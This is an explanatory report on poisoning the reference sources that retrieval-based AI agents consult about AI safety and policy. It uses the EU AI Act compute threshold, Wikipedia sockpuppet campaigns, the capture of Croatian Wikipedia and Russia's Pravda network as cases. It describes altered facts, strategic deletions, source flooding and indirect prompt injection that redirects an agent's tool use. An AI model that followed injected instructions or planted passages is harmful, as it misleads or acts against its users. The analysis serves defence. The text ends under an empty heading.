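# Poisoning the reference sources that AI agents consult about AI safety and policy

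## How AI agents look up AI safety and policy, and where the text can be changed

People now often ask AI systems what a law on artificial intelligence requires, or what researchers have found out about the dangers of advanced AI. The system often searches an encyclopedia, a specialist wiki, a legal database or the open web, and writes its reply from what it finds. Poisoning means deliberately changing or adding to such a source so that AI systems that read it give answers or take actions that an attacker wants. The attacker can do this without access to the AI system itself, as long as they can write somewhere the system will read.

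An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search, and may act on what it reads, for example by sending an email as well as drafting it. A reference source is a collection of text that people or agents consult for facts. Many agents use these sources through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches short passages from a collection and a language model then answers from them. A passage is often no more than a few paragraphs, and the model usually gets it without the rest of the page. Some sources also offer a knowledge endpoint, an address where a program can send a query and get text or data back. Endpoints are easier for agents to use than pages laid out for human readers, but they also allow a passage to get from the source into the finished answer without a person seeing it.

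### One lookup, from question to advice

Suppose a company has trained a language model and asks an agent for a short compliance note on whether the model falls under the systemic-risk rules of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The company's engineers estimate that the training run used 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications.

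According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the law as consolidated on 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model counts as one with systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators are to judge with technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high impact capabilities when the computation used in training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The company is at three times that figure. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on these models, it must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once the model meets the threshold or the company learns that it will. The company may argue in the notification that its model lacks high impact capabilities. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties (evaluating the model, assessing and reducing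 systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, securing the model against theft) apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so waiting for the reply does not delay them.

To reach this answer, an agent first turns the request into one or more search queries. A search engine, or the index of a private collection, ranks stored passages by how well they match and returns the top few. The agent's software adds these to the prompt, the text the language model works from, alongside the company's question. The model picks out the threshold, compares it with 3 × 10^25 and writes the note. The agent may then draft the notification or enter the deadline in a calendar. If the note concludes that no duty arises, the agent does nothing further, which is a serious mistake in this case.

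Retrieved passages bring other people's text into the model's input. Whoever wrote the page, whoever copied it to another site, and whoever built the collection and split it into pieces may all have shaped that text. Outside text can enter more than once, because agents commonly follow a link or run a second search based on the first result, so one passage influences which passages are retrieved next. The model receives the company's request and the retrieved passages as a single run of text, and nothing in that format forces it to treat the request as an instruction and the passages only as information.

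If the agent in the example reads 10^26 in the note instead of 10^25, it will conclude that the company's model is well below the threshold, and the two-week deadline will pass unnoticed. A list from about mid-2025 by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, has 33 models that its researchers estimate took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Of the 25 with a numerical estimate, only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26. An agent with the wrong exponent would wrongly treat the other 23 as below the threshold. In April 2026, Luca Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of more models were likely to pass 10^25 within months.

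The note is also no longer a formality. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office's powers over providers from 2 August 2026 include fining them up to 3% of global annual turnover and requesting that they withdraw or recall a model. The Commission describes technical dialogue with companies as its first choice, but the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect.

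### Who can write to the sources, and who checks them

For the AI Act, the safest source is the official text, which no outsider can edit. An agent that searches the web may well find an unofficial copy instead. Law firms, consultancies and enthusiasts publish their own copies, including the law firm Mishcon de Reya and the site ai-act-law.eu. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* offers the relevant chapter in machine-readable form. These copies are useful, and an agent may find them easier to read than the official site, but each host controls its own copy and nobody outside is responsible for comparing it with the original. Even the official page needs some care, because it has a plain-language summary above the article, with a notice that the summaries have no legal force. A retrieval system that splits the page into passages can easily return the summary without the notice.

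Agents can connect more directly to court records. CourtListener is a free database of American court opinions and filings run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. On its *MCP* page, the nonprofit invites users to connect the database to Claude, ChatGPT and other AI tools for research by agents. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting language models to tools and data.) For following lawsuits over AI, this is much better than a web search, because a stranger cannot rewrite a judge's opinion there as they could a wiki article. Court files also contain the litigants' own submissions, which argue a side, so an agent has to distinguish what a party alleged from what the court held.

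Epoch AI maintains a third kind of source, a database that its own staff write and check. It also publishes a simple knowledge endpoint for language models, a file that lists datasets with download links and headline findings. An agent checking whether somebody else's model complies would need such a source, because it has to look up the model's training computation as well as the legal threshold. Where a developer has disclosed the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D (a token is a word or part of a word), the usual approximation for training computation is 6 × N × D. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25, which matches Epoch AI's figure. Where developers disclose less, the researchers infer the figure from benchmark scores. When they tested this method on models whose computation they already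 knew, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They also name 22 models that they believe are below 10^25, though they can't confidently rule out that these models exceed it. For a model near the threshold, the agent therefore has to compare an exact legal number with an uncertain estimate that only the developer can verify.

Wikipedia is much more open, since almost anyone can change most of its articles. A change usually goes live at once, and other volunteers check it afterwards if they notice it. A volunteer who finds a bad edit can revert (undo) it, and both the edit and the revert remain in the article's public history. This system relies on editors being separate people, so it is undermined by sockpuppets, which are multiple accounts that one person or firm runs while posing as different people. Organised campaigns have manipulated Wikipedia before.

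AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site about the risks of advanced AI, has a chatbot that closely follows the RAG design. It draws on the alignment research dataset, a collection of papers, books and blog posts on how to make AI systems do what people intend. In the early version that its developers described, software scraped articles from selected sources, stored them in a database and split them into fixed-size chunks. For each question, it retrieved the chunks closest in meaning and passed them to a language model, which wrote an answer citing the originals. The chatbot's source text therefore comes mainly from people whose papers and posts the maintainers select, and the maintainers say they curate for quality. Users can also suggest sources, whose text is added through a separate process, and use a feedback form to report a wrong answer or ask for a source to be removed.

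The citations are a safeguard if someone follows them, because a reader who clicks through can see whether the original supports the answer. The free download of the dataset, by contrast, can preserve errors. Anyone may build a tool on it, but a downloaded copy does not include later corrections to the source.

The Longterm Wiki covers AI safety and the organisations around it. Its author says that language models write all of it, chiefly Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Outsiders can request a page on a topic, but the author runs the models that write it. The author describes the wiki as experimental and somewhat opinionated, and warns that a percentage or letter grade without a citation may well be the model's guess. A basic page costs about $3 to $6 to generate, and a better one perhaps $10 to $30. At that price, one person can commission far more text than they can carefully check,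 so the checking must fall largely to the models or to readers who complain.

The author suggests reading the wiki through another language model, which searches it and summarises the relevant parts. This is sensible for a large site, but it puts two models between the reader and the original evidence. A person reading the page might notice that a grade has no citation and discount it, whereas the second model may repeat the grade in a fluent summary where the guess looks no different from the rest. An outsider who cannot edit the wiki can still influence it indirectly, because models that write about current organisations take facts from web pages, some of which belong to people with an interest in the result.

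Private versions of the same idea are spreading. After seeing a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the technology journalist Casey Newton set out to have a model write and update his notes on running stories. In the layout that Karpathy's followers use, the model can rewrite the wiki at any time but never changes the folder of original documents. This is worth copying because it preserves the originals to check the wiki against. Programmers' agents rely on documentation services, which supply up-to-date software manuals on request, and researchers have poisoned these services in tests.

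### Three routes of corruption

An attacker who wants to mislead the agent in the compliance example can try to change the text of a trusted page, change what else the agent finds, or address the agent directly.

A small edit changes one detail, such as a number, a date or a qualifying word, in a text that is otherwise correct. The compute threshold is an obvious target, but a change of wording can mislead just as much. The law *presumes* that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and a provider may rebut the presumption. If the altered text says that such a model *has* these capabilities, a company relying on it won't learn that it can contest the classification. The surrounding text is still true and well sourced, so the edit is hard to spot without comparing it to the original.

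An attacker can spread slanted or fabricated coverage without changing any existing page, by publishing new pages, or getting others to, until a search on the topic returns mostly the attacker's version. Slanted pages mislead by what they leave out and may contain no false sentences, while fabricated pages report things that never happened. This works best in a data void, a question on which few reliable pages exist, so that a search readily turns up unreliable ones. Dozens of sites reproduce the wording of Article 51, so it is not a data void, but the future of the threshold is closer to one. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to making it. A company planning next year's training run would want to know what will happen, but there is little authoritative text to retrieve, and many firms have a stake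 in the answer.

Indirect prompt injection, which differs in kind from both, is text in a document that an AI system reads as an instruction even though its user never gave it. The text need not be wrong about the AI Act, or even mention it. The attack works because requests and retrieved material reach the model in the same form, and it is meant to change what the agent does next, such as which tool it uses or what it sends and to whom. A chatbot that only answers questions can do no more damage than give a bad answer, but an agent with access to the company's email can also be made to send messages.

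A defence against one route can be useless against another. Comparing a passage with the official text would expose an altered threshold. It would not help against twenty articles that are accurate but one-sided, or against a sentence that makes no factual claim.

### Ordinary error, and what the model learned earlier

Much of the incorrect text that an agent reads was not put there by an attacker. For example, web pages usually print the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations with the 25 as a superscript, and software that extracts plain text often drops that formatting. When a search tool extracted text from the copies at ai-act-law.eu and Mishcon de Reya, the threshold became "1025" operations. The copy at Eduverse writes the figure as 10^25, which was extracted correctly. A capable model will probably infer the right number from context, but a simple program that pulls the number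 out of the passage will repeat the error.

INNOQ's *Classification of GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (GPAI is short for general-purpose AI), a page in an unofficial online browser for the Act, contains a less visible error. The page gives the right threshold, but its "Legal Text" for Article 51 is not the law's wording. It builds the computing test into the first condition, where the Act refers only to indicators and benchmarks. The Act puts the computing figure in a separate paragraph, as a presumption. The site's "Legal Text" for recital 99, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act, is a definition of systemic risk. The real recital 99, as Prighter reproduces it, opens by calling large generative models a typical example of a general-purpose model. Nothing suggests bad intent, and the texts look like mislabeled paraphrases, but the label gives an agent a reason to quote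 them as law.

Similar thresholds are also easy to confuse. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, used 10^26. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, praised the EU threshold as the most ambitious to date, "exceeding that of the U.S. Executive Order's 10^26 FLOP threshold". The think tank means that the EU rule is stricter and catches smaller models, but out of context the phrase implies that the EU number is larger. Figures from a single source can also be inconsistent. A September 2026 copy of Epoch AI's file for language models puts its database at more than 3,200 models, while a November copy of its web page puts it at over 3,700. Two months of additions might explain part of that gap, but hardly all of it.

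So a wrong passage is poor evidence of an attack. Poisoning differs from error in intent, which seldom shows in the text. It may show in the provenance, the record of where a text came from, who changed it, and when. A filter that treated every departure from the official wording as hostile would flag INNOQ's page and every honest paraphrase. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, would soon make it useless. But a user who gets bad advice is no better off if the mistake was innocent, and comparing the text with the official source catches a false threshold either way. Unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, an attacker deliberately picks a question that matters and can try again after a correction.

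A language model can also use information it retained from the enormous quantity of text it was trained on, without looking anything up. This information is spread through the model's internal parameters, so an editor cannot correct it by opening a single entry. Someone can poison training text too, but the change has no effect until a developer trains a model on it, and then lasts as long as that model is in use. A change to a page that an agent reads while answering a question can take effect within minutes, and it stops working once the page is corrected and the agent fetches the new version instead of an old copy. The same material can be used for both training and lookup. For example, a developer can train a model on the alignment research dataset, and a chatbot can search it.

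A model that rejected any retrieved passage contradicting its training would lose the benefit of looking things up, which is to get facts that have changed. Training does offer some protection, since a model that has seen the Act's threshold of 10^25 in hundreds of documents is less easily misled by a single altered page. But the Act empowers the Commission to amend that threshold, and once it does, a correct page will contradict the model's training.

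None of the errors above amounts to an attack on a source about AI safety or policy, and whether anyone has deliberately poisoned such a specialist source remains an open question. The evidence on deliberate poisoning comes mainly from Wikipedia, audits of commercial chatbots, and experiments in which researchers corrupt a collection and measure the attack success rate, the share of test questions on which the poisoned system gives the answer the attacker chose. The Longterm Wiki and the AISafety.info chatbot are a concern because they take in other people's text in much the same way as the systems in those experiments, and far fewer people watch them than watch Wikipedia. This exposure makes an attack feasible but does not show that one has happened. The absence of a published incident would be only weak evidence against one, because with so few people watching, an attack could go unnoticed.

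## Small edits that survive: what Wikipedia campaigns show

Wikipedia provides the best evidence of deliberate manipulation. Companies, governments and political operatives have tried to rewrite it, and because its edit histories are public, anyone can compare the text before and after.

In January 2026, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a nonprofit British newsroom, published a detailed account of one such operation, *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires*. Its reporter Claire Wilmot spent a year and a half on the story. Six former employees of Portland Communications, a London public relations firm, described how the firm got clients' Wikipedia pages changed. In 2012, a British member of parliament had found that Portland tried to remove a client's lager, Stella Artois, from Wikipedia's page on the term "wife-beater". "The question was how we could keep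 doing it without getting caught," one former employee said. The Bureau reports that after the firm was caught editing Wikipedia, it hired a middleman so that later edits would not lead back to it.

The middleman was a firm called Web3 Consulting, which Wilmot linked to a network of 26 sockpuppets. Volunteer editors began investigating the accounts in 2020 but didn't block the whole network until 2024, after almost a decade of activity. The accounts had worked on pages about Qatar, Libya's power struggle after Gaddafi, and AGRA, a farming organisation in Africa. Outsiders have described the AGRA edits most closely.

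### What the edits changed

AGRA began in 2006 as the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa, with money from the Gates Foundation, and promotes commercial seed and fertiliser to small farmers. Third World Network, an advocacy group, quotes its goal as "to double yields and incomes for 30 million farming households by 2020". In 2020 Timothy Wise, a researcher at Tufts University, published a study of national farm data which concluded that AGRA was failing to reach that goal. The edits to AGRA's Wikipedia page followed in 2020 and 2021, according to *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism*, published by the campaigning group U.S. Right to Know. Wise wrote the fullest description of them, The Elephant's *AGRA exposed for censoring criticism of its Green Revolution* (2026). He has an obvious stake, and U.S. Right to Know has published his work. But the edits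 both articles describe are in the page's public history, and the Bureau printed screenshots of two of them.

In one, an account named Abelina Müller folded the page's "Goals" section into a new section with the misspelt heading "Stretegy", moved the deadline from 2020 to 2021, and replaced the goals with less ambitious ones. This is an altered fact, like the wrong exponent in the compliance example. A reader or an AI agent checking at the end of 2020 whether AGRA had met its target would have concluded that it still had a year to go, and the agent would have cited Wikipedia for it.

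The new date does appear in a fact sheet from AGRA (2018), which sets out a strategy for 2017 to 2021 with the goal of increasing incomes and improving food security for 30 million households by 2021. An honest editor could have added this later, softer goal beside the earlier one. The edit misled readers because it removed the earlier goal just as AGRA was missing it.

Comparing the page with AGRA's own website wouldn't have exposed the change either. Third World Network says that AGRA deleted the 2020 goals from its site in June 2020 without explanation, so an agent that checked there would have found no trace of the old deadline and might well have taken the edited page as confirmed. Checking the official source works for the AI Act because the official text settles what the law is. It is much less reliable for finding out what an organisation once promised if the organisation controls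 that source and wants the promise forgotten.

A second account deleted the page's entire "Evaluation" section, which included criticism from the Alliance for Food Sovereignty in Africa and the Oakland Institute, a think tank. The account replaced it with a "Publications" section listing only AGRA's own reports. Every line of the replacement may have been accurate. If a user asked what evaluations of AGRA had found, a retrieval system searching the altered page would probably return this list as the nearest match, and the agent would summarise AGRA's view of itself. A filter that inspects each retrieved passage for false claims would miss this omission because it checks only the text that remains.

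Removing the section also removed the reference to Wise's study, so an agent that follows citations to check what it reads could no longer reach the study that way. An agent that searched more widely could still have found the criticism, because the study remained online. Wise has since updated it in *Requiem for Africa’s Green Revolution* (Wise, 2026). The criticism has also held up, and Devex's *AGRA has failed to improve Africa's food security, report finds* describes an independent evaluation that suggested AGRA had missed its headline goal of higher incomes and food security for 9 million smallholders.

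The network removed a court case from a business page. The Bureau describes it as a major terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. A lawsuit doesn't show that the accusation is true, but anyone deciding whether to work with a company would want to know about it. An agent that relied on the edited page for a background check would not report the case. It could still find the case in court records, but nothing on the page would prompt it to search them.

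The changes to Qatar's coverage were different. The former employees said Qatar wanted to keep readers from coming straight to the criticism of its human rights record. The Bureau's reporters analysed the edits and found that the accounts had added caveats to negative press or buried it under more favourable material. Reordering leaves the facts in the article, but many people read only the opening of a long one.

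An agent may be less easily misled than a person by the order of paragraphs in an article. A retrieval system should match a question about the deaths of construction workers to a paragraph about them, wherever it appears on the page. But an agent that reads only the top of an article, or asks for a general summary, is as easily misled as a hurried human reader. The new caveats are a problem in both cases because the agent reads them along with the passage.

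Pages about AI developers also contain dated promises, outside evaluations and lawsuits. A changed date is the easiest edit to catch, since an agent can compare it with an archived copy of the promise. An omission is harder to catch because the agent must first suspect that something is missing.

### Who ordered the edits

The page history shows what changed, when, and under which account name, but not who paid. The claims that Portland commissioned the work and that Qatar asked for it rest on the former employees, whom the Bureau kept anonymous because public relations staff usually sign strict non-disclosure agreements and could lose their jobs. But Wilmot told Alexios Mantzarlis, who runs a publication on digital deception, that Wikipedia's public records gave her a "huge body of evidence" to corroborate her sources (Mantzarlis, 2026, *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation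 on Wikipedia*). The accounts of six people who took part in some of the work, together with edits that match what they described, make a strong case that the arrangement existed.

Portland told *The Guardian* that its policy is to keep strictly to the rules of every social media platform. It has also said that it never endorsed editing Wikipedia, that the practice was never widespread among its employees, and that current staff do not do it. These statements do not directly contradict the former employees, since some staff could have ignored the policy.

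AGRA confirmed that it had hired Portland but said it did not know of Web3 Consulting, and that its own communications team was meant to handle any authorised updates to its page. Wilmot pointed out that updates by AGRA's team would also have broken Wikipedia's rules, because interested parties are supposed to suggest changes to independent editors. The Gates Foundation, also a Portland client, told Wise that it "was not involved in any effort to edit Wikipedia pages related to AGRA". Wise writes that it remains unclear whether the contractor was serving AGRA or the Gates Foundation. The edits to the AGRA page are certain and the link to Web3 is well supported, but nobody has established who asked for them.

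### Two larger networks

Web3's network had relatively few accounts. In 2013 volunteers traced about 250 sockpuppets to Wiki-PR, a consulting firm in Austin, Texas, that advertised that it could edit clients' pages through a network of established editors and administrators. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, responded by changing its terms of use to require paid editors to disclose that they were paid. The rule gave volunteers a clear reason to block accounts that didn't comply, but it relied on disclosure by people who were already hiding their identity. Former employees of Status Labs, a second firm started by Wiki-PR's founders, said the firm kept editing clients' articles. Much of Web3's activity also came after the rule took effect.

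The next big case was partly a fraud on the clients. Notabilias' *Three hundred eighty-one accounts, one invoice* (2026), from a consultancy's journal, recounts how administrators blocked 381 accounts in September 2015 after a two-month investigation. Volunteers named the case Orangemoody after the first account they caught. One account would write a promotional article about a business or private individual. Weeks later, a second account with no visible connection to the first would warn the subject that the article might be vandalised or deleted, and offer to protect it for about $30 a month.

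Administrators removed 210 articles along with the Orangemoody accounts. This was simpler than cleaning up AGRA's page, because the Orangemoody network had created whole articles that administrators could delete. Web3's changes were mixed with other people's work in a legitimate article, so someone had to find each one and decide what should replace it. Blocking an account does not undo its earlier edits. Editors blocked Web3's network in 2024, but according to both Wise and U.S. Right to Know, they reversed its changes to AGRA's page only after the Bureau's story in January 2026.

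### Campaigns that favour a state

Portland's work for Qatar is a state-linked campaign, and it is unusually well documented because insiders named the client and reporters could check the edits. For other states, there is often good evidence of how the accounts behaved but weak evidence of who directed them.

In July 2019, Mikhail Gruznov, an editor on Russian-language Wikipedia, filed a complaint about a group of accounts that praised officials and government projects and criticised opposition activists. According to Meduza's *Revenge of the editors* (2019), he suspected that the older accounts were helping the newer ones get their changes approved, and that the group made some neutral edits to dilute the political ones. One account had existed for six years but began seeking higher editing status only in April 2018. If Gruznov was right, the group had influenced the review process as well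 as the articles, and an AI agent that treated approved revisions as safer would have been relying on the group's own approval. Even if the accounts were coordinated, their behaviour alone cannot show whether the government ran them.

The evidence on the war in Ukraine has the same gap. Smallbones (2022), in *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's community newspaper, discussed an academic report suggesting that Russian agents had edited through sockpuppet accounts. *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024), from ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, describes a set of sockpuppets linked to a single user. They edited only the page on relations between Russia and Ukraine, where they changed statistics in a table comparing the two countries, including the size of each army. Programs can easily extract figures like these, but casual readers can't easily tell whether they are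 right. Because the figures go out of date, changing one looks like routine maintenance.

### Which edits lasted

The changes to AGRA's page stood for about five years. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, gave the Bureau a possible explanation. Blatant changes are easy to spot, he says in Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), while small ones "make narratives seem credible precisely because they are hardly noticeable".

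Two edits to AGRA's page show that size can't fully explain which edits survive. The Web3 account deleted a whole section of criticism, and that deletion survived. In July 2021 an unregistered user, whom Wilmot did not link to Web3, deleted a long section of "Critiques" and replaced it with a defence of AGRA's policy on genetically modified crops. Editors reverted that change the same day. Unlike the July edit, Web3's came from a named account and left behind a dull list of reports rather than an argument. U.S. Right to Know adds that by July editors had grown suspicious of promotional changes to the page. One pair of edits isn't enough to tell which of these differences mattered.

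Oddly, suspicious editors reverted the new deletion but left the older damage alone, probably because volunteers usually check a change by comparing it with the version just before it. Once an edit has passed that check, or nobody has checked it, people judge later changes against the altered text. Even a misspelt heading did not prompt anyone to revisit the AGRA edit. The page also seems to get little attention, since Wise notes that it falls near the bottom of Wikipedia's own quality ratings.

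The 2026 repair may have been incomplete. Wilmot said editors had put the removed research back. But the late August 2026 version of the article gives the deadline as 2020 in its opening paragraph and 2021 in its strategy section, and its references do not include Wise's study. Either the editors restored less than Wilmot believed, or someone has since removed the study again.

Pages under closer watch recover faster. *Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes edits to the page of Amish Shah, a Democratic candidate for the US Congress in Arizona. On 21 September 2026 an account deleted text describing Shah as a moderate with a reputation for working across party lines. It added references to his appearance at a 2019 health care panel organised by the Democratic Socialists of America and to his past support for Medicare for All,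 a proposal for public health insurance. An administrator restored the earlier wording on 8 October. Administrators also blocked 13 accounts, nine of which had made 163 edits to pages tied to competitive races in the ten weeks before the midterm elections. Some of the accounts gave themselves away by restoring the same text minutes or hours after administrators had blocked an earlier account for adding it.

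Even so, readers opened Shah's page about 10,800 times in those two and a half weeks, or roughly 600 times a day, just when voters were deciding. The number of people an edit can mislead depends on the page's daily readership multiplied by the number of days the edit stays up. A page with only six readers a day would reach the same total in five years. An obscure page can therefore do as much damage as a prominent one, though more slowly and with less chance that a reader objects. Neither calculation includes AI agents, because the tool behind the Shah figure was set to exclude automated readers.

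### The campaigns nobody has found

These cases aren't a random sample, because somebody discovered all of these campaigns and each had something that made discovery more likely. Orangemoody involved hundreds of accounts, the accounts behind the midterm edits repeatedly added the same text, and Portland's former staff talked. *The article in the most languages* (Grnrchst, 2025) describes how the promotion of David Woodard, a relatively obscure artist, went largely unnoticed until he had articles in 335 language versions of Wikipedia, more than any other subject.

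If crude and careful campaigns were equally common, and volunteers caught 80% of the crude ones and 10% of the careful ones, eight in nine known campaigns would be crude. Someone who studied only those would wrongly conclude that most manipulators are clumsy. These percentages are invented, and the real ones are unknown. Data on how long edits last are biased in a similar way. An edit's lifetime can be measured only after someone removes it, so the data omit edits that are still standing, which may include the longest-lived.

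Selection can also make the edits look more serious than they usually are, because journalists choose striking cases. Wilmot called the AGRA deletions "among the most egregious examples" she saw from the network, so its typical edit was presumably milder. She looked at a single network and reported only the edits she could confirm, and she found no significant Web3 work on the pages of Bill Gates, the Gates Foundation or its other signature projects. She still expects there is much more of this kind to find.

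Counts of known offenders don't show how common manipulation is. Mantzarlis, citing Wikipedia data, reports that almost 28,000 users have been identified as running sockpuppets, but that figure covers every kind of deception, including paid work. Pirate Wires' *How Wikipedia is Becoming a Massive Pay-to-Play Scheme*, an opinionated critique, says that Wikipedia's own list of undisclosed paid editors includes more than 200 companies. Long lists may mean that manipulation is rampant or that volunteers are good at catching it, and we can't tell which without an estimate of how much they miss.

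### How hard Wikipedia is to falsify

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism does not think its investigation discredits Wikipedia. In March 2026 an account on X claimed the story had exposed the site as "corrupt to its core", and Elon Musk, who owns the rival encyclopedia Grokipedia, endorsed the post. The Bureau's *To put it simply, it’s hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia* calls the claim a complete distortion and says the story showed how difficult it is to make paid edits there.

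Several clients have paid for Wikipedia edits that didn't last. The Signpost (2026) quotes Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, complaining about mounting bills for work on his Wikipedia page, including a monthly fee of "10k" that nobody had mentioned to him. Volunteers later undid the edits. In a second Bureau investigation, reporters noticed edits that played down the connection between Epstein and Peter Mandelson, a former British ambassador. *Is time running out for Wikipedia?*, a post on the blog of the agency Beutler Ink, reports that volunteers banned two accounts in January 2026 and that the deleted material was restored to Mandelson's article. The volunteers acted only after reporters alerted them.

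Statistical evidence also suggests that controversy protects an article. In *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (2019), Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated the political leanings of Wikipedia editors from their past edits and compared the articles they worked on. Articles written by a balanced mix of opposing partisans tended to be of higher quality than those written by like-minded groups, and their editors' debates were longer and more focused on substance. This is a correlation, and quality is not the same as resistance to a paid editor, but the result fits the cases of Shah and AGRA. Shah's page had supporters and opponents with a reason to look at every change. AGRA's critics had just as strong a reason, but there is little sign that they were watching the page, and Wise went through its history only after reading Wilmot's story.

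The Bureau's claim is therefore sound, but it covers only publishing misinformation. Someone who adds a false statement to Wikipedia has to support it with a source, and any reader can check the source or ask for one. A deletion leaves nothing on the page to check, and most of the damage in the Portland case came from deletions and changes of emphasis. An agent can reasonably trust a cited statement in a busy article on AI regulation, where people who want opposite laws read each other's edits. It has much less reason to conclude that nobody has criticised or sued a small AI company just because the company's rarely edited page doesn't mention it.

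## Slanted, flooded and fabricated coverage

Volunteers could undo the Wikipedia edits described so far once somebody noticed them, but on the Croatian-language edition, the people responsible for undoing bad edits were making them. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators, the volunteers who can block accounts and lock pages, introduced far-right bias and falsehoods, and reverted or banned editors who objected. Sources can also mislead without anyone tampering with their existing pages, when hundreds of sites copy one claim or somebody publishes reports of events that never happened.

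### A whole edition under one group's control

Between 2017 and 2020, Croatian Wikipedia's article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist Ustasha regime during the Second World War, called it a "collection and labor camp". The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) report in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* that the Croatian article also gave historians' counts of the dead the same weight as the much lower estimates of known Holocaust deniers. The article cited sources, so it would have passed a check by an AI agent that only looked for citations.

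Editors had complained since about 2007, and newspapers had covered the problem since 2010, but the wider Wikipedia community did not ban the group's leader, who also used sockpuppets, until November 2020. The Wikimedia Foundation published its assessment in June 2021. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) explains that an outside expert wrote the assessment anonymously and that the opinions in it are formally the expert's own. The expert called the case "project capture", by analogy with state capture, in which a private group takes over a country's institutions. The Foundation's head of trust and safety conceded that the Foundation had not adequately understood some of the risks.

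The assessment put much of the blame on a 2003 decision to give Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian their own editions alongside the joint Serbo-Croatian one. Editors could then sort themselves by politics, so each edition lost the disagreement that usually keeps articles fair and accurate. Kharazian and colleagues point out that the split can't be the full explanation, because the Serbian edition also came from it and largely avoided capture. They interviewed editors of both editions and propose that the Croatian one was a more valuable target, had been slow to open its administration to newcomers, and relied on personal ties more than formal rules. This explanation is plausible, but two cases can't show which of the three factors mattered most.

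An agent can't judge a captured article by the signs of quality that work on other Wikipedia pages. Here, an article could go years without being reverted, and so look settled, because the people who would have reverted it had been banned. Comparing language editions would have exposed the Jasenovac article at once, but specialist sources on AI safety usually have no second edition to compare. One person runs the models that write the Longterm Wiki, and the maintainers of AISafety.info choose what its chatbot reads. Neither arrangement is a sign of bad faith, but outsiders couldn't overrule the people in charge if they became biased.

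### Ten thousand articles a day

The Pravda network relies on volume rather than on control of a trusted source. Its sites look like local or topical news outlets and republish material, often machine-translated, from Russian state media, Russian officials and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced its administration to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or about one every 8.5 seconds.

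Hardly anyone reads the Moscow-based network's articles. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that one of the network's main English sites averages 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, concludes that the articles are meant for search engines and AI systems. The American Sunlight Project calls this "LLM grooming", which means publishing so much that large language models (LLMs) absorb the claims in training or retrieve them when they search. The low readership fits that theory, but it would also fit an operation that measures its success by the number of articles it produces. Russian campaigns have been known to exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

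The articles have reached sources that people do read. A search by the disinformation research lab DFRLab and the Finnish firm CheckFirst found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (March 2025). Nearly four-fifths of the links were on Russian (922) and Ukrainian (580) pages, and 133 were on English ones. A page that links to the network doesn't necessarily repeat propaganda. Many of the Ukrainian pages recorded Russian military losses, an unlikely theme for the Kremlin. DFRLab interprets bursts of new links as signs of strategy, but a count of links can't show whether they came from a campaign or from editors who cited whatever their searches returned.

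Journalists and bloggers have made the same mistake. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) identified 919 sites that had linked to the network in the year to July 2025 and examined one page from each of the 303 that published in English. On 81% of these pages, the writer treated the Pravda article as a credible source. Another 11% mentioned its Russian origin without saying that it belonged to an influence operation, and only 3% gave that context. The pages that treated it as credible included some at *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes*, although more than three-quarters of the sample came from commentary sites. The sample covers only writers who had chosen to link, so the 81% doesn't measure how many journalists would be fooled. It does show that respectable outlets that link to the network seldom warn their readers about it. ISD adds that search engines treat links as a sign of trust, so even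 linking to an article to refute it may help it rank higher.

This makes circular citation possible, in which sources seem to confirm each other but all go back to a single origin. A Wikipedia editor cites a Pravda article, a reporter relies on Wikipedia, and a later editor cites the reporter. An agent that checks a claim by looking for agreement will find three sources where there is only one. Suppose that one honest, independent report of an event triples the odds that it happened. Five such reports multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, but five copies of one report should still only triple them. Copies are rarely labeled as copies, so an agent may mistake them for independent reports and become far too confident.

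### The dispute over the network's effect

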